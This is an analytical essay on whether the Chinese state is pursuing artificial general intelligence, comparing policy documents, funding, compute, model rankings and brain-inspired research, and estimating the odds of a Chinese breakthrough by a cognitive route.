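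The number of full-time staff would help distinguish a serious programme from a popular keyword. A professor who adds his name to seven student papers may look more important in CSET's data than an engineer who spends five years on one system. Data on job moves would also be useful. If experienced LLM developers began leaving companies like Moonshot for BIGAI, that would suggest people with a lot to lose believed in Zhu's approach.

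Contracts are another source, because they show what buyers think is worth paying for. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes a newer project that uses thousands of procurement documents to study what AI the Chinese military buys and from whom. Tenders can reveal needs that scientific papers don't mention, but they don't prove that any supplier can build the system requested. The most secret purchases are also unlikely to be public.

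The best evidence of capability is a result that outsiders can reproduce. Developers would release the program or let others run it, and outsiders would test it on tasks the developers hadn't seen. RoboChallenge already does something similar for robots, and outsiders could test BIGAI's Tongtong in the same way. Unlike a count of publications, which can only go up, such tests can also show failure, and a clear failure would be as informative as a success.

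Large models are much further along in this respect. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, identifies at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems that anyone can download. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it led a well-known ranking of models for front-end coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A coding ranking doesn't measure general intelligence, but people outside China could at least try the model themselves.

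That openness may not last. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If the regulators impose these limits, outsiders will have to judge those models largely by what their makers publish, as they already do with Tongtong.

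## Whether general AI is a goal of the Chinese state

Analysts mostly read official documents to try to work out what the Chinese government wants from this research, because papers and tests can show only what the researchers are doing. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Matthew Johnson conclude from the official documents that the state is pursuing AGI and AI adoption together. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Will Rinehart and others have read many of the same documents and think Beijing mainly wants AI used across the economy.

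### The case for AGI as a state goal

CSET made its case in reply to op-eds by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Both had praised China for putting AI to use while American companies pursued AGI. CSET agreed that China was ahead in adoption but said it had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". In their report on embodied AI, Hannas and colleagues describe China as working towards "two goals simultaneously", a richer country and AGI. They think adoption can help with AGI because machines learn as they work.

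The state has also supported the research through institutions. In 2023, BIGAI and Peking University founded a national key laboratory with "general AI" in its name, and only the central government can grant that status. According to the World Robot Conference brochure on BIGAI, the Ministry of Education supports a scheme to train AGI researchers, and Beijing's leaders mentioned Tongtong in the city's 2024 work report. The officials involved probably don't consider AGI a fantasy.

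Johnson (2025), a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, goes further than CSET. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, he calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's technology planners. He thinks Beijing's strategy inseparably combines adoption, which brings growth and political legitimacy, with breakthroughs, which free China from foreign technology and could lead to an AGI that the Party controls. So he doesn't count a policy that is mostly about adoption as evidence against an interest in AGI. That is reasonable, since governments often want several things at once, but it makes his view hard to test because he also counts adoption policies as evidence for it.

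### The case for adoption first

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story of a US–China race to AGI powerful but misleading. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

At a Washington event, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether Xi Jinping wouldn't find even a small American lead "nearly intolerable" if he believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy. Rinehart, of AEI, takes up this question and argues that China's leaders are in a different race, to get AI into every part of the economy as quickly as possible.

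*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why the Chinese state might put adopting AI ahead of pursuing AGI. Chan argues that many people in China doubt that current methods will lead to AGI soon, and don't expect the first country to reach it to win everything. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at the Beijing summit in January 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown that it works. If he is right, it makes sense to let American companies pay for the expensive experiments. Chan also compares "AI+", the government's adoption drive, with its 2015 "Internet+" plan. He writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that the benefits depended on how well countries used it.

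### What the documents say about 通用人工智能

| Document | Issuer | Does it name 通用人工智能? | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council (the central government) | Once, in a research topic | Provinces and ministries, with industry targets to 2030 |
| Readout of a Politburo meeting, April 2023 | The Party's Politburo | Yes | A signal to all officials, without targets |
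| Measures to promote general AI, May 2023 | Beijing city government | Yes, in the title | The city's own departments |
| Guidelines on explainable, generalizable AI, January 2025 | National Natural Science Foundation | The title has 可通用, "generalizable" | Scientists who apply for its grants |
| Readout of Xi's study session, April 2025 | The Politburo | No | A signal to all officials, without targets |
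| "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | State Council | No | Provinces and ministries, with adoption targets |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | Yes, in half a sentence | All levels of government to 2030, with no AGI target |

The State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) with an order that every province and ministry "carefully implement" it. The plan's research topics include 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". Johnson treats this as the start of the state's AGI policy, whereas Chan calls it a passing mention. The plan's main objectives support Chan's reading. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the objectives for 2030 include a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and "major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence", but general AI is not among the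 main objectives. The plan therefore set a national deadline for one part of the cognitive route.

Johnson also cites the plan's call for AI with 强泛化能力, "strong generalization capabilities". This is an ordinary technical term for doing well on data that a model didn't see in training, which narrow systems such as spam filters also have to do. Later in the article, he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name, although he has already quoted the plan using the term.

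The Politburo called for attention to general AI at a quarterly meeting on the economy in April 2023 and told officials to guard against the risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. Heide saw the call as a shift because policymakers had rarely mentioned general systems before.

A follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained that general AI, "also known as strong AI", can draw inferences as people do, while specialised AI can only do particular tasks. Chan cites the article as evidence that the leaders meant "general-purpose AI". The article's example, a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, fits the large models of 2023. But "strong AI" is an old name for machines with human-like minds, and the article compares general AI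 with people. The newspaper doesn't seem to have distinguished clearly between the two meanings.

Beijing's city government published its measures a month later. Most of them help companies build and use large models, for example by pooling computing power and opening up training data. Chan finds "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeable in documents like this. But the measures also include a section on "exploring new paths" (探索通用人工智能新路径), which names general agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI. This section is close to the cognitive route and is the best match in these documents for what CSET describes. But it is city policy, and the city was already paying for BIGAI.

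In January 2025, the science foundation issued national guidelines seeking research on "humanlike cognitive learning", active perception and embodied agents, as part of a programme on explainable and generalizable AI. The programme's grants could well advance AGI, but a foundation that funds basic science in every field would probably support such research even if AGI were not a state goal. The guidelines also don't oblige any ministry or province to do anything.

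### One speech, two readings

Analysts' interpretations differ most clearly on Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025. It was the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Rinehart quotes Xi on China's factories, data and huge market, and notes that state television's headline included "application-oriented". Johnson quotes Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and regards the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI.

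Both quotations are genuine. In the official readout, Xi also says that China can gain the lead in AI only through breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. Rinehart omits this statement, which doesn't fit a government that cares only about applications. Xi also invoked the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the Party's term for concentrating national resources on a strategic task. But he singled out high-end chips and basic software for this effort. He didn't mention general AI, and a country needs good chips to improve its factories even if it isn't pursuing AGI.

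Johnson reads other texts just as generously. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用大模型 ("general large models") and models for particular industries. "General" here only distinguishes a model like DeepSeek's from one built for an industry such as steelmaking, but Johnson concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". He also cites a speech about superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive as evidence of what the "Party-state" now believes, though it is better evidence of what Alibaba believes.

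### From "AI+" to the five-year plan

The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 have the same official rank as the 2017 plan. They set targets for new AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. They also encourage research on various approaches to AI, so Johnson has a point that the policy isn't only about existing products. But he describes its targets as "AGI-linked", and a country could meet all of them with agents that fall well short of AGI.

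The 15th Five-Year Plan brought the term "general AI" into the country's main planning document. After encouraging innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, the planners add 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the 2017 research topic doesn't count.

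Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates the term as "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. She thinks officials are interested but in no hurry, because they left the subject out of the government's 2026 work report, released at the same time. *Çin Hükümet Raporu*, a Turkish-language report on the draft plan by the state news agency Xinhua, instead uses "yapay genel zeka", which follows the English word order and means "artificial general intelligence". This translation weakens the claim that "AGI" is simply a foreign misreading, though it doesn't settle what the planners meant.

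A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that this mention of AGI matters more than the one in 2017, since five-year plans usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders. That is a good reason to take the plan's numerical targets seriously, but it is less persuasive for "explore", because a governor's failure to explore something is hard to show. Another commenter there pointed out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in some 140 pages. AI as a whole gets 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan.

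In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party had already listed embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces among future industries and asked for "diverse technology road maps", according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026). This fits CSET's view that China is keeping several approaches open. But the Party presented both technologies, along with hydrogen and 6G, as new drivers of growth.

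### Statements since then

At a meeting with ministers in January 2026, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. He wanted a whole-of-nation effort on domestic technology but warned provinces against reckless spending, as TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports. In February, Premier Li Qiang asked for large-scale commercial use of AI, along with early planning for "new technologies and new paths", according to etnet.

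No central statement since March seems to go further than the five-year plan. On 29 June the State Council discussed AI and promised to build very large computing clusters faster and to support companies that do basic research and "frontier exploration". Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention general AI. In July Xi announced help at the World AI Conference for developing countries that want to build up their own AI, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026).

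The Chinese state does support frontier research, which can include work on AGI. But its leaders did not call AGI a national goal in 2026, despite many chances to do so.

### Cities, institutes and companies

People who write that "China" wants AGI are often describing the aims of a city or a company. Beijing's city government founded BIGAI in 2020, well before ChatGPT, so it was not just following a fashion. Other local governments adopted the term after the Politburo used it. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition for more than 120 companies in Ulanqab, a city with large data centres. Anhui province held one with over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up there.

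These contests look more like attempts to attract business than local trials of a national AGI strategy, which is how Johnson sees them. Local officials get promoted for visible results in industries that the central government favours, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains, and it is easy to put "general AI" in the name of a competition.

Provinces seem to take up numerical targets more reliably than the goal of general AI. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year AI plan, repeats the State Council's 90% target for devices and agents and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry. Chongqing also has an institute for general AI, but its leaders will probably worry more about meeting the targets.

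Companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot openly aim for AGI, and Beijing doesn't stop them. The firms' ambitions used to be fairly distinct from the state's, but the distinction became less clear when the state bought part of DeepSeek. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as having no conventional business model and attributes its valuation partly to the expectation of long-term state support. If officials keep funding a company whose founder calls AGI its destination, that will be better evidence for CSET's view than half a sentence in a plan, though they may just want to own part of a national champion.

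Asia Society also found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. This definition makes AGI hard to separate from adoption, because an agent adopted to do part of an accountant's job gets close to AGI as it becomes able to do the whole job and most other office jobs.

### What the money shows

Public funding might be better evidence of the state's priorities than speeches, but nobody publishes a Chinese budget for AGI. The available figures also cover very different kinds of funding.

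| Recipient | Reported amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| BIGAI and Zhu's other research, about five years | Several hundred million dollars | Research funding |
| China Brain Project, first five years | 5 billion yuan | Research funding, much of it for medicine and basic science |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan | Investment, with matching money from provinces |
| Bank of China's plan for the AI industry | 1 trillion yuan | Bank finance |
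| Chip companies | Up to 500 billion yuan | Planned subsidies |

The figures for the investment fund and the bank come from American Affairs. MERICS cites Bloomberg for the chip subsidies. If Zhu received as much as $500 million, that would be about 3.6 billion yuan. With the whole brain project added, the total would be 8.6 billion yuan, about a seventh of the investment fund alone.

Many ministries and cities fund embodied AI, and there is no reliable total. The largest figures are often targets. In February 2025, for example, the city of Beijing announced a plan for some 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. These are goals for the industry and give little indication of how much the city will spend.

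Hangzhou's rewards for AI companies are a smaller but more direct sign of what a government wants. The city pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source, and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. It also offers vouchers that cover up to 60% of the cost of renting computing power, through a programme worth 10 billion yuan over four years. A company can use the vouchers to train a more general model or to improve a shopping assistant.

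This comparison supports the adoption reading less strongly than the totals suggest. Scientists need less capital than chip factories, especially if they share Zhu's preference for small data, and banks expect their loans to be repaid. More importantly, CSET counts large models as one of China's paths to AGI, so some of the money for computing may also be funding AGI. Still, the figures show that the state isn't relying mainly on the cognitive route.

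The central government's newer major science project on new-generation AI could provide more evidence of whether general AI is a state goal. Its office published a first open call for proposals on 17 June 2026. Teams had until 17 July to apply, usually with no more than ten institutions each, and their leaders must spend at least six months a year on the work. The office didn't give a total budget in the notice. The call covers only "open" projects, so the office may assign others directly to chosen institutes.

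### Funding research or racing to be first

Much of the disagreement depends on what "pursuing AGI" means. If it means paying for research that could lead there, China is clearly doing it, but so is the United States, whose government supported Zhu's research for years. If it means organising a national effort to get there first, the public record doesn't show one. China's atomic bomb and satellite programmes in the 1950s and 1960s had central leadership, priority in getting scientists and materials, and a definite product. The documents describe nothing comparable for AGI and give it no deadline, budget or responsible agency.

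The evidence supports CSET's claim of a "state-sponsored pursuit", which requires AGI to be a goal only in the weaker sense. Johnson's claim of a "top-priority project" requires something close to the stronger sense, which he doesn't establish. Rinehart and Chan are right that national policy puts adoption first, but that doesn't mean Beijing has no interest in AGI, since a government can want AGI eventually without caring much whether it gets there first.

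Comparisons with the United States can also mislead, because analysts often compare Chinese government policy with the statements of American companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, finds the two governments' plans strikingly similar. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread it widely. The main difference he sees is that China gives the state a larger role. Chinese and American AI companies also have fairly similar ambitions, although American ones tend to predict AGI sooner.

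ChinaTalk notes that some Americans have called for a "Manhattan Project for AI" because they assume that China is rushing to build AGI. If China is only funding research and keeping its options open, these Americans may start a race that Beijing hadn't planned. But a long-term programme could also produce a breakthrough, and Americans who watched only for a crash effort might miss it.

### Evidence that would settle it

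In February 2026 Chan proposed three signs of a Chinese race to AGI and found none of them: Beijing importing as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could get, taking over the data centres of companies like Alibaba to pool their computing power, and stopping its best models from being open source.

The chip test can only show whether Beijing is in a hurry to reach AGI. Beijing has limited imports partly to protect its own chip companies, and a government that expected AGI in 20 years might do the same. The other two signs have become a little less reassuring since he wrote. Officials now want very large computing clusters, and regulators were reported in July to be considering limits on foreign access to the best models. Neither amounts to a race, since limits on access might be about security and clusters also serve ordinary users. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks the government's computing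 plans aim more broadly to get more out of the hardware China already has.

A secret programme is possible, but officials have openly used the term 通用人工智能, and a very large effort would be hard to hide because the companies would notice losing the chips, electricity and experienced engineers it needed.

Grants from the new science project may be the most useful future evidence. If most of them go to chips, industrial software and models for factories, the adoption reading will look stronger. Large, long-term grants for cognitive architectures, brain-inspired learning or machines that learn on the job would support CSET's view. Johnson's view would require more evidence, including a state agency in charge of reaching AGI, with its own budget and a target date. Provincial leaders would also need a reason to care about AGI, such as a target that affects their promotion, as they now have for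 the number of people using AI agents.

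## Who is ahead, and what cognitive research could change

Who is ahead is a separate question from what Beijing wants, and the answer depends on what people measure. An essay in American Affairs complains that Americans judge the race by model benchmarks, data centres and timelines to AGI, and rarely by what the Chinese emphasise. None of these measures would detect a lead in a still unproven method, which is the kind of lead CSET worries about.

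### Released and unreleased models

The best released models are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The testing company Artificial Analysis compiles the index from nine tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download) and had scored 46 on the same version of the index in October.

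It is unclear what a 19-point gap means in practice, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such gaps into time. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on a second index, designed for comparisons over time, and Fable 5.2 had 368. Kimi was 93 days behind an earlier Claude that had reached the same level. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in models that anyone can download.

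The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, to 93, because Moonshot hadn't released anything better.

Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers, the best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

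One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. But the new version also includes more science, where Kimi is weak. Kimi completed 34% of a set of research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Kimi beat all the American models in the comparison.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones. This is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States, since some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed. The figures leave out models that the public can't use, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers and which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outsiders can't tell who has the best unreleased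 model, though they can see who has the most computing power to train one.

### Chips, users and robots

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. By the end of that year, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's chip ownership data.

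Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data to put China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts. The difference from 15% doesn't show a decline, because the 15% counts calculations by location and the 11% counts electricity by owner. Measuring electricity probably overstates China's share of computing, since China's own chips tend to need more power for the same work. If Chinese chips needed twice as much power as everyone else's, 11% of the gigawatts would supply only about 6% of the calculations.

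Analysts who want to count calculations often use "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines these as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Peak speed is also a rough guide, because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips.

Chinese models do best on usage. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, were Chinese ones with open weights. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes that count from a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Chinese models' share of companies' usage on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

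But closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The periods don't match, but developers seem to send a lot of routine work to cheap Chinese models and pay much more for hard tasks. OpenRouter's data also excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it can't show which country's AI has more users.

China has a large lead in robotics hardware. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, or 54% of the world's total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Shenzhen alone has more than 57,000 businesses connected with robotics, according to American Affairs.

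The lead in robot software is less clear. Chinese models topped the RoboChallenge ranking early in 2026, but Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 has since sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, PYMNTS reports. Sorting parts is more repetitive than RoboChallenge's household jobs, so the success rates aren't comparable. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the general model Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If general models keep improving at this, American strength in large models will carry over into robot software, although companies will still need to build the robots.

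### What Lin and Yao think

At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, well above Epoch's figure of about five times. He also said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that American laboratories put a huge amount of their computing into next-generation research, while serving customers uses up most of what Chinese companies have. This may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

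Suppose a Chinese company has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 to serve customers, while an American rival has 500 and uses half to serve customers. That leaves 20 units for research at the Chinese company and 250 at the American one, so a fivefold gap in total computing power becomes about a twelvefold gap in research. If these proportions are roughly right, the American lead in unreleased models could be larger than the lead of about three months that the public can see.

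Lin thought a shortage of chips might also help, because it forces companies to design their software and hardware together, which rich companies have little reason to do. Even so, Bloomberg reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that China can't yet make the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and that its businesses are less willing than American ones to pay for AI. But he thought the core obstacle might be a shortage of people willing to take risks on new paradigms, since Chinese teams are already good at improving proven methods. According to NDTV, he told an audience in Beijing in June that he wanted to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, and suggested that the country's advantage might be in smaller, more efficient models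 for everyday tasks.

Both men build large models for big companies and were talking mainly about that business. Zhu Songchun is an obvious exception to Yao's complaint, because he has committed most of his career to an unfashionable paradigm. Yao's remark is still relevant to CSET's argument, which depends on China being the country that makes the new discovery.

### Distillation

Some American officials think Chinese developers have stayed close through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

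The dates make it unlikely that distillation is the whole explanation. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was released publicly around 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3. Training a very large model from scratch usually takes months, so Fable 5 could only have influenced the later stages, though Moonshot may have used older American models as well. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that distillation contributed at most a little. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

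A company can only distil a model that already exists. If the official is right, Chinese companies can use distillation to follow closely but will find it hard to overtake. This matters little for the cognitive route, because no other developer has a more advanced equivalent of Tongtong for BIGAI to copy.

### CSET's argument for surprise

Hannas and colleagues think the usual comparison of data, chips, talent and energy is "dangerously misleading", because it assumes that both countries are competing in the same arena. They warn that if large models disappoint, Western developers may be badly placed to fall back on something else, and that China's wider range of research may then give it an advantage. They don't set this out in numbered steps, but for China to surprise everyone in this way, four things would have to be true:

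1. Large models stall short of AGI.
2. A cognitive route succeeds.
3. China leads in that route.
4. Its rivals can't copy the result in time.

The best support for the first premise is that large models still don't learn on the job and are bad at judging which research is worth doing. The main objection is their record since 2023, which includes the mathematics that critics had called out of reach. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The premise is also vague about hybrids. If a large model with a new kind of memory reached AGI, Tang Jie could say the old approach had succeeded, while Zhu could still say it had stalled.

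The human brain supports the second premise, since it runs on 20 watts and develops general intelligence from a childhood's worth of experience. Hannas and colleagues also cite AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players using deep learning and reinforcement learning, both of which drew partly on neuroscience. But engineers can't tell which of the brain's features matter just from the fact that it works, and AlphaGo could only play Go. Tongtong has passed only its developers' own tests, and SpikingBrain got most of its abilities from an ordinary LLM.

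The first two premises also affect each other. If thousands of well-paid engineers can't get a machine to learn continually, the problem may be hard for everyone, including researchers who start from the brain. But a stall would free a lot of talent and money for other ideas.

### Monoculture and solar panels

For the third premise, Hannas and colleagues rely on the idea that American research has become a "monoculture", a farming term for growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. They quote François Chollet, then at Google, who said LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". They also say commercial interest in LLMs has already made it harder for American academics to study anything else.

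Chollet's complaint has some merit, because a young researcher who could earn a fortune improving an LLM gives up a great deal to work on spiking neurons. But even a small share of American research can be a lot of research. Chollet himself left Google and co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that combines deep learning with programs that write other programs. He announced it in January 2025, the same month CSET published his complaint.

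Chinese researchers are also drawn to large models. Huang Tiejun of BAAI now favours the transformer, and CASIA helped build a large model in Wuhan. The Chinese government has not chosen the cognitive route over the others.

The other argument for Chinese leadership is a comparison with solar panels. Early this century the Chinese government decided to lead the world in making them and invested in the industry, which brought innovation and economies of scale. China now makes at least 75% of the world's panels. Hannas and colleagues suggest that strategic investment in alternatives to LLMs could repeat this success. They add that if the right approach takes a long time to develop, a directed effort may beat companies looking for quick profits.

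The history of solar power suggests instead that China would catch up quickly after a breakthrough in cognitive AGI elsewhere, not that it would make the breakthrough. Bell Labs in New Jersey demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and German subsidies later created much of the early demand for Chinese panels. By then everyone knew that the product worked, and manufacturers had to make it cheaper, which Yao says Chinese teams do well. Nobody has a working cognitive AGI to make cheaper, but humanoid robots are much more like solar panels because their cost depends on factories and supply chains.

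### The same research in the West

CSET's 2023 survey has no Western counterpart, but the best-known Western projects give a fair idea of what one might find.

In neuromorphic computing the two sides look roughly level. Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2024. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses up to 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey has more neurons but fewer synapses. Researchers in Manchester, Heidelberg and Dresden have also built brain-inspired machines. None of these machines has come close to general intelligence.

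The West appears to be ahead in mapping and simulating brains. In 2024 an international team led from Princeton published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation with simple leaky neurons, and used it to predict which neurons make a fly feed. BAAI's worm model is more detailed but has only 136 neurons. In 2025 an American project funded by an intelligence research agency published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with some 500 million synapses.

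American funding for this has also been larger. The BRAIN Initiative, the US government's main programme for brain research, had $680 million in 2023, almost as much as the China Brain Project reportedly got for its first five years. Its budget fell to about $400 million in 2024. Much of the money on both sides is for medicine and basic science, so we can't infer much about AI from either budget.

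Western laboratories are also strong in world models. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent critics of LLMs, left Meta and raised about $1 billion in 2026 for a company that builds world models. His former colleagues at Meta had trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates small worlds that a person or a program can move around in.

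Research on cognition itself is the closest match to Zhu's. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum described a program that learned a new handwritten character from a single example. It made errors 3.3% of the time when recognising the character again, compared with 4.5% for people. Zhu's team published its program for intelligence-test puzzles nine years later. Tenenbaum also coauthored *Dark, Beyond Deep*. From 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme on machine common sense that aimed to match what an 18-month-old child knows, and Tongtong's makers are following a similar plan.

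China doesn't have a general lead on the cognitive route. It has more robots, and it has BIGAI, a public institute with hundreds of millions of dollars and a single theory of AGI. BIGAI has no obvious Western counterpart. Western researchers usually work on narrower questions with grants that last a few years. This difference could matter if BIGAI's theory is right.

### Copying a breakthrough

The fourth premise has the least support in CSET's reports. Hannas and colleagues have a section on China's "first-mover advantage", but it is mostly about values and political control and doesn't explain why other countries couldn't follow.

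The recent history of large models suggests that rivals could copy a breakthrough quickly. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after the first closed model of that standard, although OpenAI hadn't published the method behind its reasoning models. American companies might copy Chinese work even faster, since they have more chips and Chinese institutes publish a great deal. If a machine could learn general intelligence from small data, the approach Zhu prefers, it would be cheap to develop in the United States as well as in China.

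A lead that depended on hardware would last longer. If AGI needed the experience of a million robots, China could build them much sooner than the United States. A short lead might also be enough if the first AGI could speed up AI research. If research ran at ten times the normal pace, a rival that took 100 days to match the first version would by then be behind by the equivalent of 1,000 days of normal progress. But that argument applies to AGI by any route, and today it favours the American companies.

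### Multiplying the premises

Each premise's probability has to assume that the earlier premises are true. The third, for example, is the chance that China leads if large models have stalled and a cognitive route has worked. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true. The next table shows this calculation for a sceptic and for someone sympathetic to CSET. The numbers are illustrative, and no data could determine them precisely.

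| Premise | Sceptic | Running total | Sympathiser | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models stall | 0.3 | 30% | 0.6 | 60% |
| A cognitive route succeeds | 0.3 | 9% | 0.5 | 30% |
| China leads in it | 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.7 | 21% |
| Rivals can't copy it in time | 0.3 | 1.4% | 0.5 | 10.5% |

The sympathiser thinks each premise is at least fairly likely, but their combined probability is only about one in ten. The two people's totals differ by a factor of nearly eight, although they aren't very far apart on any single premise. Given the Western research, 0.7 looks too high for the third premise. Lowering it to 0.5 would reduce the sympathiser's total to 7.5%.

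Even a 1.4% chance may deserve some attention, since people insure their houses against less likely events, but it is far too low to be anyone's main forecast.

### What the chain leaves out

Cognitive research could matter even if large models keep improving. A method that let an LLM learn for months without forgetting would be very valuable to any company that had it, and it might well come from neuroscience. Hannas and colleagues make the related point that insights from one approach can catalyse others. The gain from such a method would go mainly to whoever could add it to the best existing model. At present that would probably be an American company, unless the inventors kept the method secret or gave it to a Chinese company first.

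The chain also doesn't cover what happens if large models stall and nothing replaces them. The sceptic's numbers put the chance of that at 21% (0.3 × 0.7) and the sympathiser's at 30% (0.6 × 0.5), so both consider it much more likely than a Chinese surprise. If large models did stall this way, Moonshot and its Chinese rivals would probably catch up within months, and whoever used the existing technology best would gain the advantage. China's factories, robots and cheap models would matter more than they do now.

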